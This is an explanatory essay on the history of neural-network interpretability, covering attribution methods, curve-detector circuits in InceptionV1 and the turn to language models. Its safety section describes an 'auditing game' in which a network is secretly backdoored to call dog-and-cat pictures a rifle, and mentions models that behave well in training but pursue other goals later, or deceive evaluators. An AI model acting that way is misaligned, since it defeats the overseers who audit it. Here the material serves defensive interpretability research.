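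*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, complete and stable from one training run to the next. If income and spending are nearly interchangeable, one network may rely on income and an equally good one on spending. A ranking can then be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked. This matters most to a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model, and less to a bank's auditor, who needs to know only which feature the bank's own model uses.

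### Deciding what an explanation is for

Chaszczewicz found that explanation methods for other kinds of data had followed the same course as saliency maps. In each case, a method became popular before anyone had settled what it should explain. With text, researchers first treated attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word, as explanations. Others then found quite different weights that gave almost the same output, and later studies disagreed about whether those tests were fair.

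Zachary Lipton had raised this problem in 2016 in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objecting that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to define their goals before developing more methods. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for their explanations and only 11% as including a user study. These figures are approximate, since the team checked just 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 22.

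They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution. More than half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, compared with 29% who cited rigorous research. Although 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, about three quarters found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. The sample is small, and people can feel helped and still be wrong, but the responses suggest that people get something from these methods that the benchmarks don't measure.

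Stating the goal of an attribution would often settle the choice of method. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed a decision needs the model run again with that income. Someone who asks why their score differs from that of an average applicant could use SHAP, if they accept its rule for dividing the difference among the inputs.

### Better tests

Another response is to improve the tests of faithfulness. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined one such test, using a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches of each scan in the order given by a saliency map and measured the area under the network's confidence curve. A smaller area suggests a more faithful map. They repeated the test with different ways of removing a patch.

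| Ranking | Black patches | White patches | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When the removed patches are replaced with black squares, all the methods look about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse. Attention masking shows clear differences between the methods. The network was a transformer, which processes an image as patches that exchange information. Attention masking stops it from using the removed patches at all, so it doesn't have to process black squares that weren't in its training data.

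Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on how one removes the patches. Their evidence for which method ranks first is weak, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are nearly tied in every column. How the methods compare with random removal changes much more, and a hospital that used black patches could wrongly conclude that no map was useful. The network was also right on only 57% of test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the results may differ for a better one.

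### Models built to be explained

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for important decisions, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A short list of rules or a small scoring table is its own explanation. In the ICML position paper, Rudin and her co-authors also prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they add that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so explanations after training are often the only option.

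The company Guide Labs has tried to narrow that gap. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who include Julius Adebayo, describe a language model called Steerling-8B. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "sports" or "gradient descent optimization", and added a layer that represents these concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next word *y* is then an exact sum:

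$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept *c*, and ρ(*y*) is the remainder, which no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "goal" gets 2.0 from "sports", 0.3 from "law" and −0.1 from the remainder, for a total score of 2.2. Removing the "sports" contribution lowers the score to exactly 0.2. The attribution correctly predicts the effect of changing a concept because this last step is linear, which is one of the exceptions that Bilodeau and colleagues allow.

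The model also learned by filling in masked words in text. A user can therefore measure a word's influence by masking it and running the model again, without creating an unfamiliar input as black patches do.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow as the models got larger.

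Steerling-8B is still far from a short list of rules. The sum shows how much "sports" contributed to a word, but it doesn't explain how a large transformer computed the strength of "sports". The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a user who trusted the label would miss the bias.

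## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: from single neurons to circuits

Pixel attributions don't show the steps between the image and the prediction. Researchers can describe those steps in words only if a network's units respond to things people can name. Activation maximization had suggested that many units do, but someone still had to look at each synthetic image and choose a label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgement with a measurement.

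### Scoring units against labelled concepts

They assembled a large set of images with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels marked the exact pixels where a concept appeared. For each unit, they kept only the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this region *M* with the labelled region *L* for each concept. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together, over the whole dataset:

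$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

If a unit's region and the "lamp" region each cover 1,000 pixels and overlap in 500, the score is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold that an overlap of 77 pixels would meet in this example. They report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks compare.

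In their most important experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to label single units. A 2013 study had found that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and applied a random rotation, which replaces every unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. With only two units, one for dogs and one for cars, a rotation of 45 degrees would give one mixture that responds to both and another that responds to the difference between them. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's predictions stay the same. But the layer's units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts after the rotation, which suggests that in this network the individual units were more meaningful than random mixtures of them.

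The method can find only concepts on its list. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Human raters accepted its labels for 71% of the interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted labels written by people for 91% and 82% respectively. The units also reflected the training task. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour.

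This work was still part of explainable AI. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges funding from DARPA's programme.

### Attribution to hidden features

Labeling a unit doesn't show whether it affected a particular prediction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimated this by multiplying each hidden unit's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. It displayed the results next to synthetic images of what each unit detects.

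In the earlier dog and cat example, Grad-CAM merged two filters into one map. Google's method shows them separately, so a user learns that the dog's face added 2 to the dog score and the cat's ears subtracted 1.8. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user can ask whether the floppy ears mattered, which is a more natural question than whether one pixel's colour did.

The Google researchers knew that attribution methods were in doubt, but they argued that attribution between neighbouring layers is better justified, because an activation times its weight is exactly what one unit adds to a weighted sum in the next layer. The weights stay fixed while the activations change with each photograph, so a researcher who wants to understand the network in general, rather than one prediction, can study the weights directly.

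### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues built a research programme on this in *Zoom In*. They made three claims, which they explicitly called speculative:

- **Features** are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often just a single neuron.
- **Circuits** consist of features and the weights that connect them, and researchers can study them rigorously.
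- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues compared their claims about neural networks with three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might be false. If universality were false, for example, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a few important networks and start again whenever those changed.

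Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some believed that image networks respond mostly to texture, and that people had misunderstood the neurons that seemed meaningful. The Circuits project therefore began with a feature simple enough to test thoroughly.

### How to test a curve detector

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. The network was trained only to name objects, so its training did not directly reward detecting curves.

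Activation maximization produced curves every time, even when the search rewarded variety. Because such images can mislead, the team also examined how unit 3b:379 responded to real photographs. It was active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The categories matched different activation levels well, and the strongest activations reliably came from curves.

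Strong activations are very rare, however, and many weak ones came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. The team explains the rest by labelling errors and noisy images. This is plausible, since attributions to the previous layer revealed faint curves in many of the other images, and Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves after hours of sorting. But the same team made the labels and interpreted the attributions, and the 55% alone would not rule out a second, weaker function.

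Another problem with photographs is that many of those that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks. To test curves without clocks, the researchers drew simple curves on plain backgrounds. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so it doesn't need a clock to respond strongly. Changing a curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Angles made of two straight lines activated the unit weakly, but its activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner.

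The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations, so a genuine curve detector can still be unreliable.

The researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the ten units. As the photographs turned, that unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose, which supports the idea that the ten detect the same shape at different angles. Together they cover the full circle of orientations except for a few gaps, which other units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill.

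### Reading the weights

These tests measure only the unit's output for a given input. Olah and colleagues also looked at how the network builds the unit. The detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image.

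When the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights in this grid form a curve. At each point along that curve, an early detector that responds to a small piece of curve at roughly the right angle raises the later detector's activation. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they lower the later detector's activation.

A toy version with four orientations, leaving out the positions, shows what this accomplishes. Let $E_\theta$ be the activation of the early detector for orientation θ, and let the later detector compute

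$$L_\theta = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_\theta - E_{\theta + 180°})$$

Suppose an image contains a curve at 0°, and somebody then rotates the image by 90°:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detectors, original image | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Later detectors, original image | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early detectors, rotated image | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Later detectors, rotated image | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

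The early detector for 180° responds weakly to a curve facing the wrong way, and the subtraction removes this false response. Something similar may happen in InceptionV1, since *Curve Detectors* reports such "echoes" on the opposite side for the early curve detectors but not for those in mixed3b.

The last two rows contain the same numbers as the first two, shifted by one column, because every later detector follows the same rule relative to its own orientation. In the real network, the grid of weights also rotates with the detector. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such symmetry throughout InceptionV1's early layers, where features come in sets of rotated, resized or recoloured copies. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore mostly needs to check that the other nine follow the same pattern. Olah and colleagues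 acknowledge choosing the four curve detectors in their diagram because their weights were especially clean.

They also tested a prediction by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it developed curve detectors and several of the other families they had found in InceptionV1. The design forced the rotated copies to exist, so only the choice of which features to copy counts as evidence.

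#### Writing the detector by hand

The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve detectors from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues set every weight of a small network by hand, using only the algorithm they believed they had found. They then showed both sets of detectors drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did.

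This is strong evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves roughly as InceptionV1 does, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else, because the comparison used drawn curves and photographs contain much more. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they accept that the detectors might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

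### A car detector made of windows and wheels

Later in the network, in layer mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. Its weights connect it to window and wheel detectors in earlier layers. Windows raise its activation when they appear at the top of its field of view, and wheels raise it when they appear at the bottom.

Suppose the weight for windows is 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. If the window and wheel detectors each have an activation of 3, an upright car gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. An upside-down car has its wheels at the top and its windows at the bottom, so it gives −3 − 3 = −6, which the ReLU turns into zero. As with the dog-head circuit, a saliency map couldn't reveal that the arrangement matters. The weights give a prediction about upside-down cars that anyone can check.

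Olah and colleagues considered it an advantage over other interpretability research that claims about small circuits can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* raised a related concern, that many methods build intuition from individual examples. Olah and colleagues had not yet met their own standard everywhere, and in *Zoom In* the editing test for the dog-head circuit was only a plan.

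### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues also met their biggest obstacle while studying the car detector. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate neuron for cars. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

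Some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesized to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, so it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Neurons with several meanings make weights much harder to interpret. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to understand. But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, most of which may be accidental, so describing the circuit in terms of neurons no longer explains how it works.

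Sparse autoencoders provided part of the answer four years later. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the same early layers, where they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and uncovered additional curve detectors in the gaps between the known orientations. This supports the broader version of the first claim, that features are directions, and means the original list of ten neurons was incomplete.

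### Do readable neurons matter?

Even a neuron with one clear meaning might contribute little to the network's predictions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image networks. They first measured how strongly each unit favoured one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

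Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for ships and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so selective units mattered less, though this was mostly due to the early layers. In a large ImageNet network, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods focused on highly selective units, such as activation maximization, may be misleading.

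The warning applies less to curve detectors than it first seems. Curves occur in many objects, such as clocks, cups and wheels, so a curve detector might have an average activation of 5 for clocks and 4 for the other classes, which gives a selectivity of only 0.11. By this measure it is unselective, and the experiment found that unselective units matter at least as much as selective ones. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so they couldn't say whether their result extends to features. Deleting one unit at a time can also underestimate each unit's importance. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both ruins the prediction.

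But their experiment does expose a gap in the evidence from photographs and drawings, which shows that a unit detects curves but not that the network's answers depend on it. The later layers provide some of the missing evidence, since units for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect. In their 2026 review, Hu and colleagues treat selectivity and causal contribution as separate questions. They cite work from 2026 that again found selectivity to be a poor guide to importance, but also experiments by Bau and others in which changing interpretable units did alter a network's behaviour.

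### Months of work on ten neurons

In *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) set the goal of studying all of InceptionV1, an already old network with about 10,000 neurons. The researchers first expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. At ten neurons per study, covering the whole network would take about 1,000 studies.

*Curve Detectors* argues that a full investigation is rarely necessary, because a synthetic image and a few photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function quickly. This seems too optimistic, because people in the human studies described earlier often misjudged what a unit would respond to after seeing such images. Symmetry is a better reason to think that not every neuron needs a full investigation, since some neurons are copies of one another, although this is mostly true of the early layers and the copies are not always exact.

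The team also chose curves deliberately as an easy case, hoping to convince sceptics that at least one kind of meaningful feature exists. Curves are similar to edges, which nearly everyone accepts that networks detect, they are simple to draw, and their detectors lie only a few layers from the pixels. InceptionV1 may have been an easy network to interpret, too. Google's researchers used it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they didn't know why. But Bau and colleagues found more distinct concepts in VGG and ResNet than in InceptionV1, although Morcos and colleagues note that such counts can depend on how many units a network has.

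Some of the project's other findings were less obvious. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Nobody had set out to find them, but they make sense because a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. Labelling other units can take considerable judgement. One in the next layer, 4a:406, looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that at this depth, whether to call something a shape or an object is partly subjective.

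### Universality and scale

The third claim, universality, had the weakest support in 2020. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". They wrote that establishing universality would require finding the same features in several layers of many networks and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Two features can be highly correlated and still be different, as detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies would be.

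Later evidence suggests that universality may hold better for algorithms than for individual components. Hu and colleagues cite studies, mostly of language models, in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. If the same is true of vision networks, researchers would need a new catalogue of neurons for each network but might be able to reuse a description of how networks detect curves.

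Larger networks have not made the work easier. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found the units of newer vision models no easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1. Some researchers have therefore automated the search for circuits. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* scores the connections in AlexNet by how much they contribute to one of its 1,000 classes and deletes the lowest-scoring ones, to find the smallest network that still recognises that class. A refined version kept an average of only 6% of a network per class and was slightly more accurate than the full network. But each circuit needed about 93% of the weights in the first layer, compared with about 5% in the sixth. Early features serve almost every class, so explaining even one class involves understanding most of the early features. Automation finds the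 connections that matter, but a person still has to work out what they compute.

Another option is to shrink the network before studying it. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a model with 60 million parameters that predicts how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. Researchers compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters and comparable accuracy, small enough for them to examine the inner workings. The compact models for different neurons shared similar early filters, a limited form of the universality that Olah and colleagues proposed. Each of these models predicts one kind of brain response, though, and a classifier that distinguishes 1,000 classes may not compress nearly as well.

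## Why researchers moved from inputs to internals

Computing a saliency map takes one backward pass, while studying ten curve detectors took months. There are three main explanations for why some researchers chose the slower work anyway: attribution methods had failed, researchers wanted to answer a different question, and language models and worries about AI safety had changed what people needed from interpretability. Dates and the researchers' own statements support all three, but each explains only part of the shift.

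### Where the name came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he first used it publicly in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In* in March 2020. In a 2024 statement quoted there, he recalls that many colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps, and that he wanted the term to distinguish his work on circuits from those methods. When he started an interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the term for its goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

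The other statement describes a walk Olah took with a senior colleague shortly before leaving Google. The colleague, thoroughly put off by saliency maps, told Olah that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would make such people realise his work was different and "give it a second look".

These are recollections from several years later. Olah had also told the story in his February 2023 talk, without mentioning saliency maps. But the timing is plausible, because he places the scepticism around 2018, when the randomization tests appeared.

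The timing suggests, though, that these failures did not cause the research itself. Google traced its March 2018 work on hidden neurons to the experiments behind DeepDream in 2015. Activation maximization dates from 2009, while the earliest critique of saliency maps that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite is from 2016. Olah was therefore studying hidden neurons before most of the critiques appeared. The critiques better explain why he wanted a new name than why he did the work.

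A method's failure also does not determine what researchers do next. Someone who distrusts a saliency map can try to make a better one, as happened with integrated gradients, or use a simpler model that needs no map.

### What a perfect map would leave out

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Google announced in March 2018, came out months before the main paper on randomization tests. It made two complaints about pixel maps, neither of which concerned their accuracy. First, a single pixel means little without its neighbours, and its value changes with the lighting even if the object stays the same. Second, the usual map covers only one class and leaves out what the hidden layers detected. Google's researchers wrote that by applying attribution to those layers, "we change the questions we can pose".

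Suppose a flawless map for a photograph of a Labrador marks one ear. The network in the article has several detectors for floppy ears, which respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, lengths and surroundings. The map shows which part of the photograph influenced the output, but not which of these detectors responded or how later layers combined the ear with the snout and fur. Integrated gradients leaves out such steps by design, because it is implementation-invariant.

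The article's choice of method also suggests that distrust of gradients was not the main motive for studying internals. It attributed predictions to hidden units instead of inputs, but still used a gradient to estimate each unit's influence. Although the researchers suspected that no existing attribution method was quite right, they wrote that the exact method didn't matter for their purposes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gave another argument for studying weights. A network has far too many possible inputs to check them all. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, while a linear classifier that gives such images a single score has only 100 weights and a bias. Saliency maps avoid the problem by describing the network's behaviour near one input. The weights are a finite description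 of its behaviour on every input, much as a compiled binary is of a program's behaviour.

Studying only realistic inputs, an approach Olah says he once favoured, greatly reduces the variety that researchers have to understand. It still leaves a great deal, because almost any object can enter a photograph from any side. His argument is a good reason to want to read the weights, but it doesn't show that people can. He expected this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program.

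Researchers were already interested in hidden layers before 2018. Davies and Khakzar point out that research on internals emerged at about the same time as research on explaining single outputs. They suggest that the latter received more attention at first because most networks were classifiers, trained to give one label for each input. A language model learns from a huge variety of text and can then do many different tasks, so it is natural to ask what it has learned in general. On this view, the study of internals became more popular but did not make explanations of single outputs obsolete. A doctor, for example, may still need to know why a network called a particular scan malignant.

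### Safety, language models and money

Olah's interest in safety also predates the move to language models. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), posted that November, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah hoped interpretability would help make AI safe. Olah called the post a "pretty accurate description" of his views. For Olah, the most important use was auditing: before releasing an AI system, developers would inspect what it had learned, and start again if they found something dangerous.

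Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example to label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. A saliency map would probably help little, because it needs an input and the auditor has no reason to try a picture with both animals. Someone reading the weights might notice that the dog and cat detectors both feed into "rifle".

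Olah made a similar argument in a 2021 call for research proposals. Developers can test for problems they expect, but not for those nobody has thought of. A model might even behave well during training and pursue other goals afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, adds that a model's behaviour is poor evidence when the suspected problem is deception. He compares relying on it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

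Olah described the most ambitious aim in 2023 as being able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. No number of explanations of individual predictions can establish that. He acknowledged that circuit research was nowhere near establishing it either.

Not all researchers were motivated by safety. Olah stressed in 2019 that his ideas came from a wider group around Distill, the online journal he had founded, and that not everyone in the group shared his views on safety. Safety was one of his own reasons, but he said in 2023 that he was moved most by his belief that neural networks are full of beautiful structure.

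The move to language models came in 2021. Amodei writes that when he and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they decided to make interpretability central to the company and apply it to language models. Funding for outside researchers also grew. Olah wrote for Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $1 million over two years per project. The foundation later recommended $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger, according to its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. Part of this was for course materials and mentoring, which bring in new researchers.

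These developments came after *Zoom In*, so they can't have started the turn to internals, but they probably explain much of its growth. The early results may also have helped attract the money. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), a safety researcher reported being much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than four years earlier, and credited Olah. By 2024 the field's connection to AI safety was so close that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) said the two main things that set the field apart were its strong motivation towards AI safety and its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely.

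### Language researchers were already looking inside

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both studied language models before the newcomers arrived, give a different account. They say researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been analysing the insides of networks since at least 2016 and only occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision.

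One of the main tools for studying internals was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. For "The cat meows for dinner", a probe for parts of speech should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun. If it does, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Probes soon proved to have a problem similar to that of saliency maps. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations of text than from trained ones. A probe's success could therefore depend more on the probe than on the network. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In the same period, others debated whether attention weights explained a model's predictions.

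Some NLP researchers also intervened on neurons. In 2019, one group identified important neurons in translation systems and changed their activations to control the translations. In activation patching, another kind of intervention, researchers copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use in neural networks to two papers from 2020.

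In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the new community, instead credited patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in a language model. He classed patching as mechanistic interpretability but not the paper, even though the paper used patching. This suggests that by 2022 the label depended partly on who had done the work.

The change was sharper in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method. Vision also strongly influenced how people saw machine learning as a whole. Saphra examined the papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2020 and found that more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the major language conferences. Even in vision the break was not complete, since Zeiler and Fergus had studied hidden units in 2013 and *Network Dissection* had labelled them in 2017. The circuits work mainly added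 a detailed reading of the weights between units.

The newcomers also contributed to the study of language. Saphra and Wiegreffe single out the work on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "B" after "ABABA". Attention heads are components that move information between words. Some look for an earlier "A", and others pick out what came after it. Previous research had mostly described attention heads one at a time, but this work explained how they cooperate.

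The two communities had little contact at first. Many NLP researchers didn't know the mechanistic community existed, and those who did complained that it ignored their work. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some mechanistic researchers opposed publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous AI.

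### A new label for old methods?

Some critics go beyond the complaint about missing citations and suspect that the new name let researchers use methods similar to the old ones without answering the old criticism. Olah's account gives this some support, since he says he chose the name partly to win over people who had dismissed the field.

The meaning of the term has also become much looser. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

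- research on the causal steps inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- any research by the community that grew up around the term
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

A probe counts as mechanistic in the second sense even if nobody has tested whether the network uses what the probe finds. Calling the work mechanistic does not remove the weakness that researchers identified in 2018.

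Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no shared standard for evaluating its research.

A claim about a circuit can be tested because it names parts of the network that someone can change. In the earlier car example, the window and wheel detectors each contributed 6 of the car detector's activation of 12. If that is right, switching off the wheel detectors should reduce the activation to 6. If it stays at 12, the claim is wrong.

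Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this into a definition. For them, an explanation is mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the neural network itself, not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to a useful rule of thumb.
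- It describes, step by step, how causes inside the network produce the output.
- It is falsifiable, so a test could show that it is wrong.

Explanations of a network's internals also have to match its intermediate steps. For example, a network might compute $x^2 - y^2$ by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying their difference by their sum. For *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, the first method gives 25 − 9 and the second gives 2 × 8, which both equal 16. The two methods always give the same output, so an explanation can predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong method. But if the network uses the second method, changing the 8 inside it to 10 should change the output to 20.

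They set a similarly strict test for saying that an activation represents a property, such as the subject being plural. A probe must detect the property, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Inserting the information into the activation for a sentence with a singular subject must make the model more likely to treat the subject as plural. Probing alone tests only the first requirement.

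This answers the criticism for claims that researchers have tested in this way, but not for a neuron label that rests on a synthetic image alone. Gradients can also predict the effect of a small change to an input, but a circuit adds a testable claim about the steps between input and output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also separates the two communities poorly. NLP researchers who intervened on neurons before 2020 already met much of it, while some well-known mechanistic work falls short. The definition requires a causal chain without unexplained gaps. This would seem to exclude induction heads, which Saphra and Wiegreffe note cover only part of the path from input to output. The definition works better as a standard for judging individual explanations, whoever produces them.

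### How far each explanation goes

The failures of saliency maps explain why Olah wanted a new name and why his colleagues needed persuading. They don't explain the work on hidden neurons that came before most of the critiques, or why medical researchers kept using Grad-CAM. They explain even less about the shift in NLP, where saliency maps were never the main method.

The limits of even a perfect saliency map better explain why some researchers looked inside the network than the failures of existing maps, which they could have tried to repair. But those limits were there from the start, so they can't explain why interest in internals grew so much after 2020. Language models, safety concerns and new funding can explain that growth, although they came too late to account for DeepDream or the first probes. Mechanistic researchers were using gradient attribution again by 2023, which would be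 surprising if its failures had been their main reason for turning away from it.

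## Language models: sparse features and the return of gradient attribution

Chris Olah, who had named his field partly to set it apart from saliency maps, also helped bring gradients back. In early 2022, Neel Nanda was working at Anthropic on ways to find which parts of a language model matter for a given answer. Nanda recounts in *Attribution Patching* that Olah suggested using gradients to approximate each part's effect. This would be faster than testing the parts one at a time, which is impractical because language models have far too many.

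Neurons with several unrelated meanings made it hard to find circuits in language models, as they had in InceptionV1. Researchers therefore replaced neurons with learned features, and later combined those features with gradients.

### How a transformer processes text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.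 Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as in an image classifier.

### Five features in two dimensions

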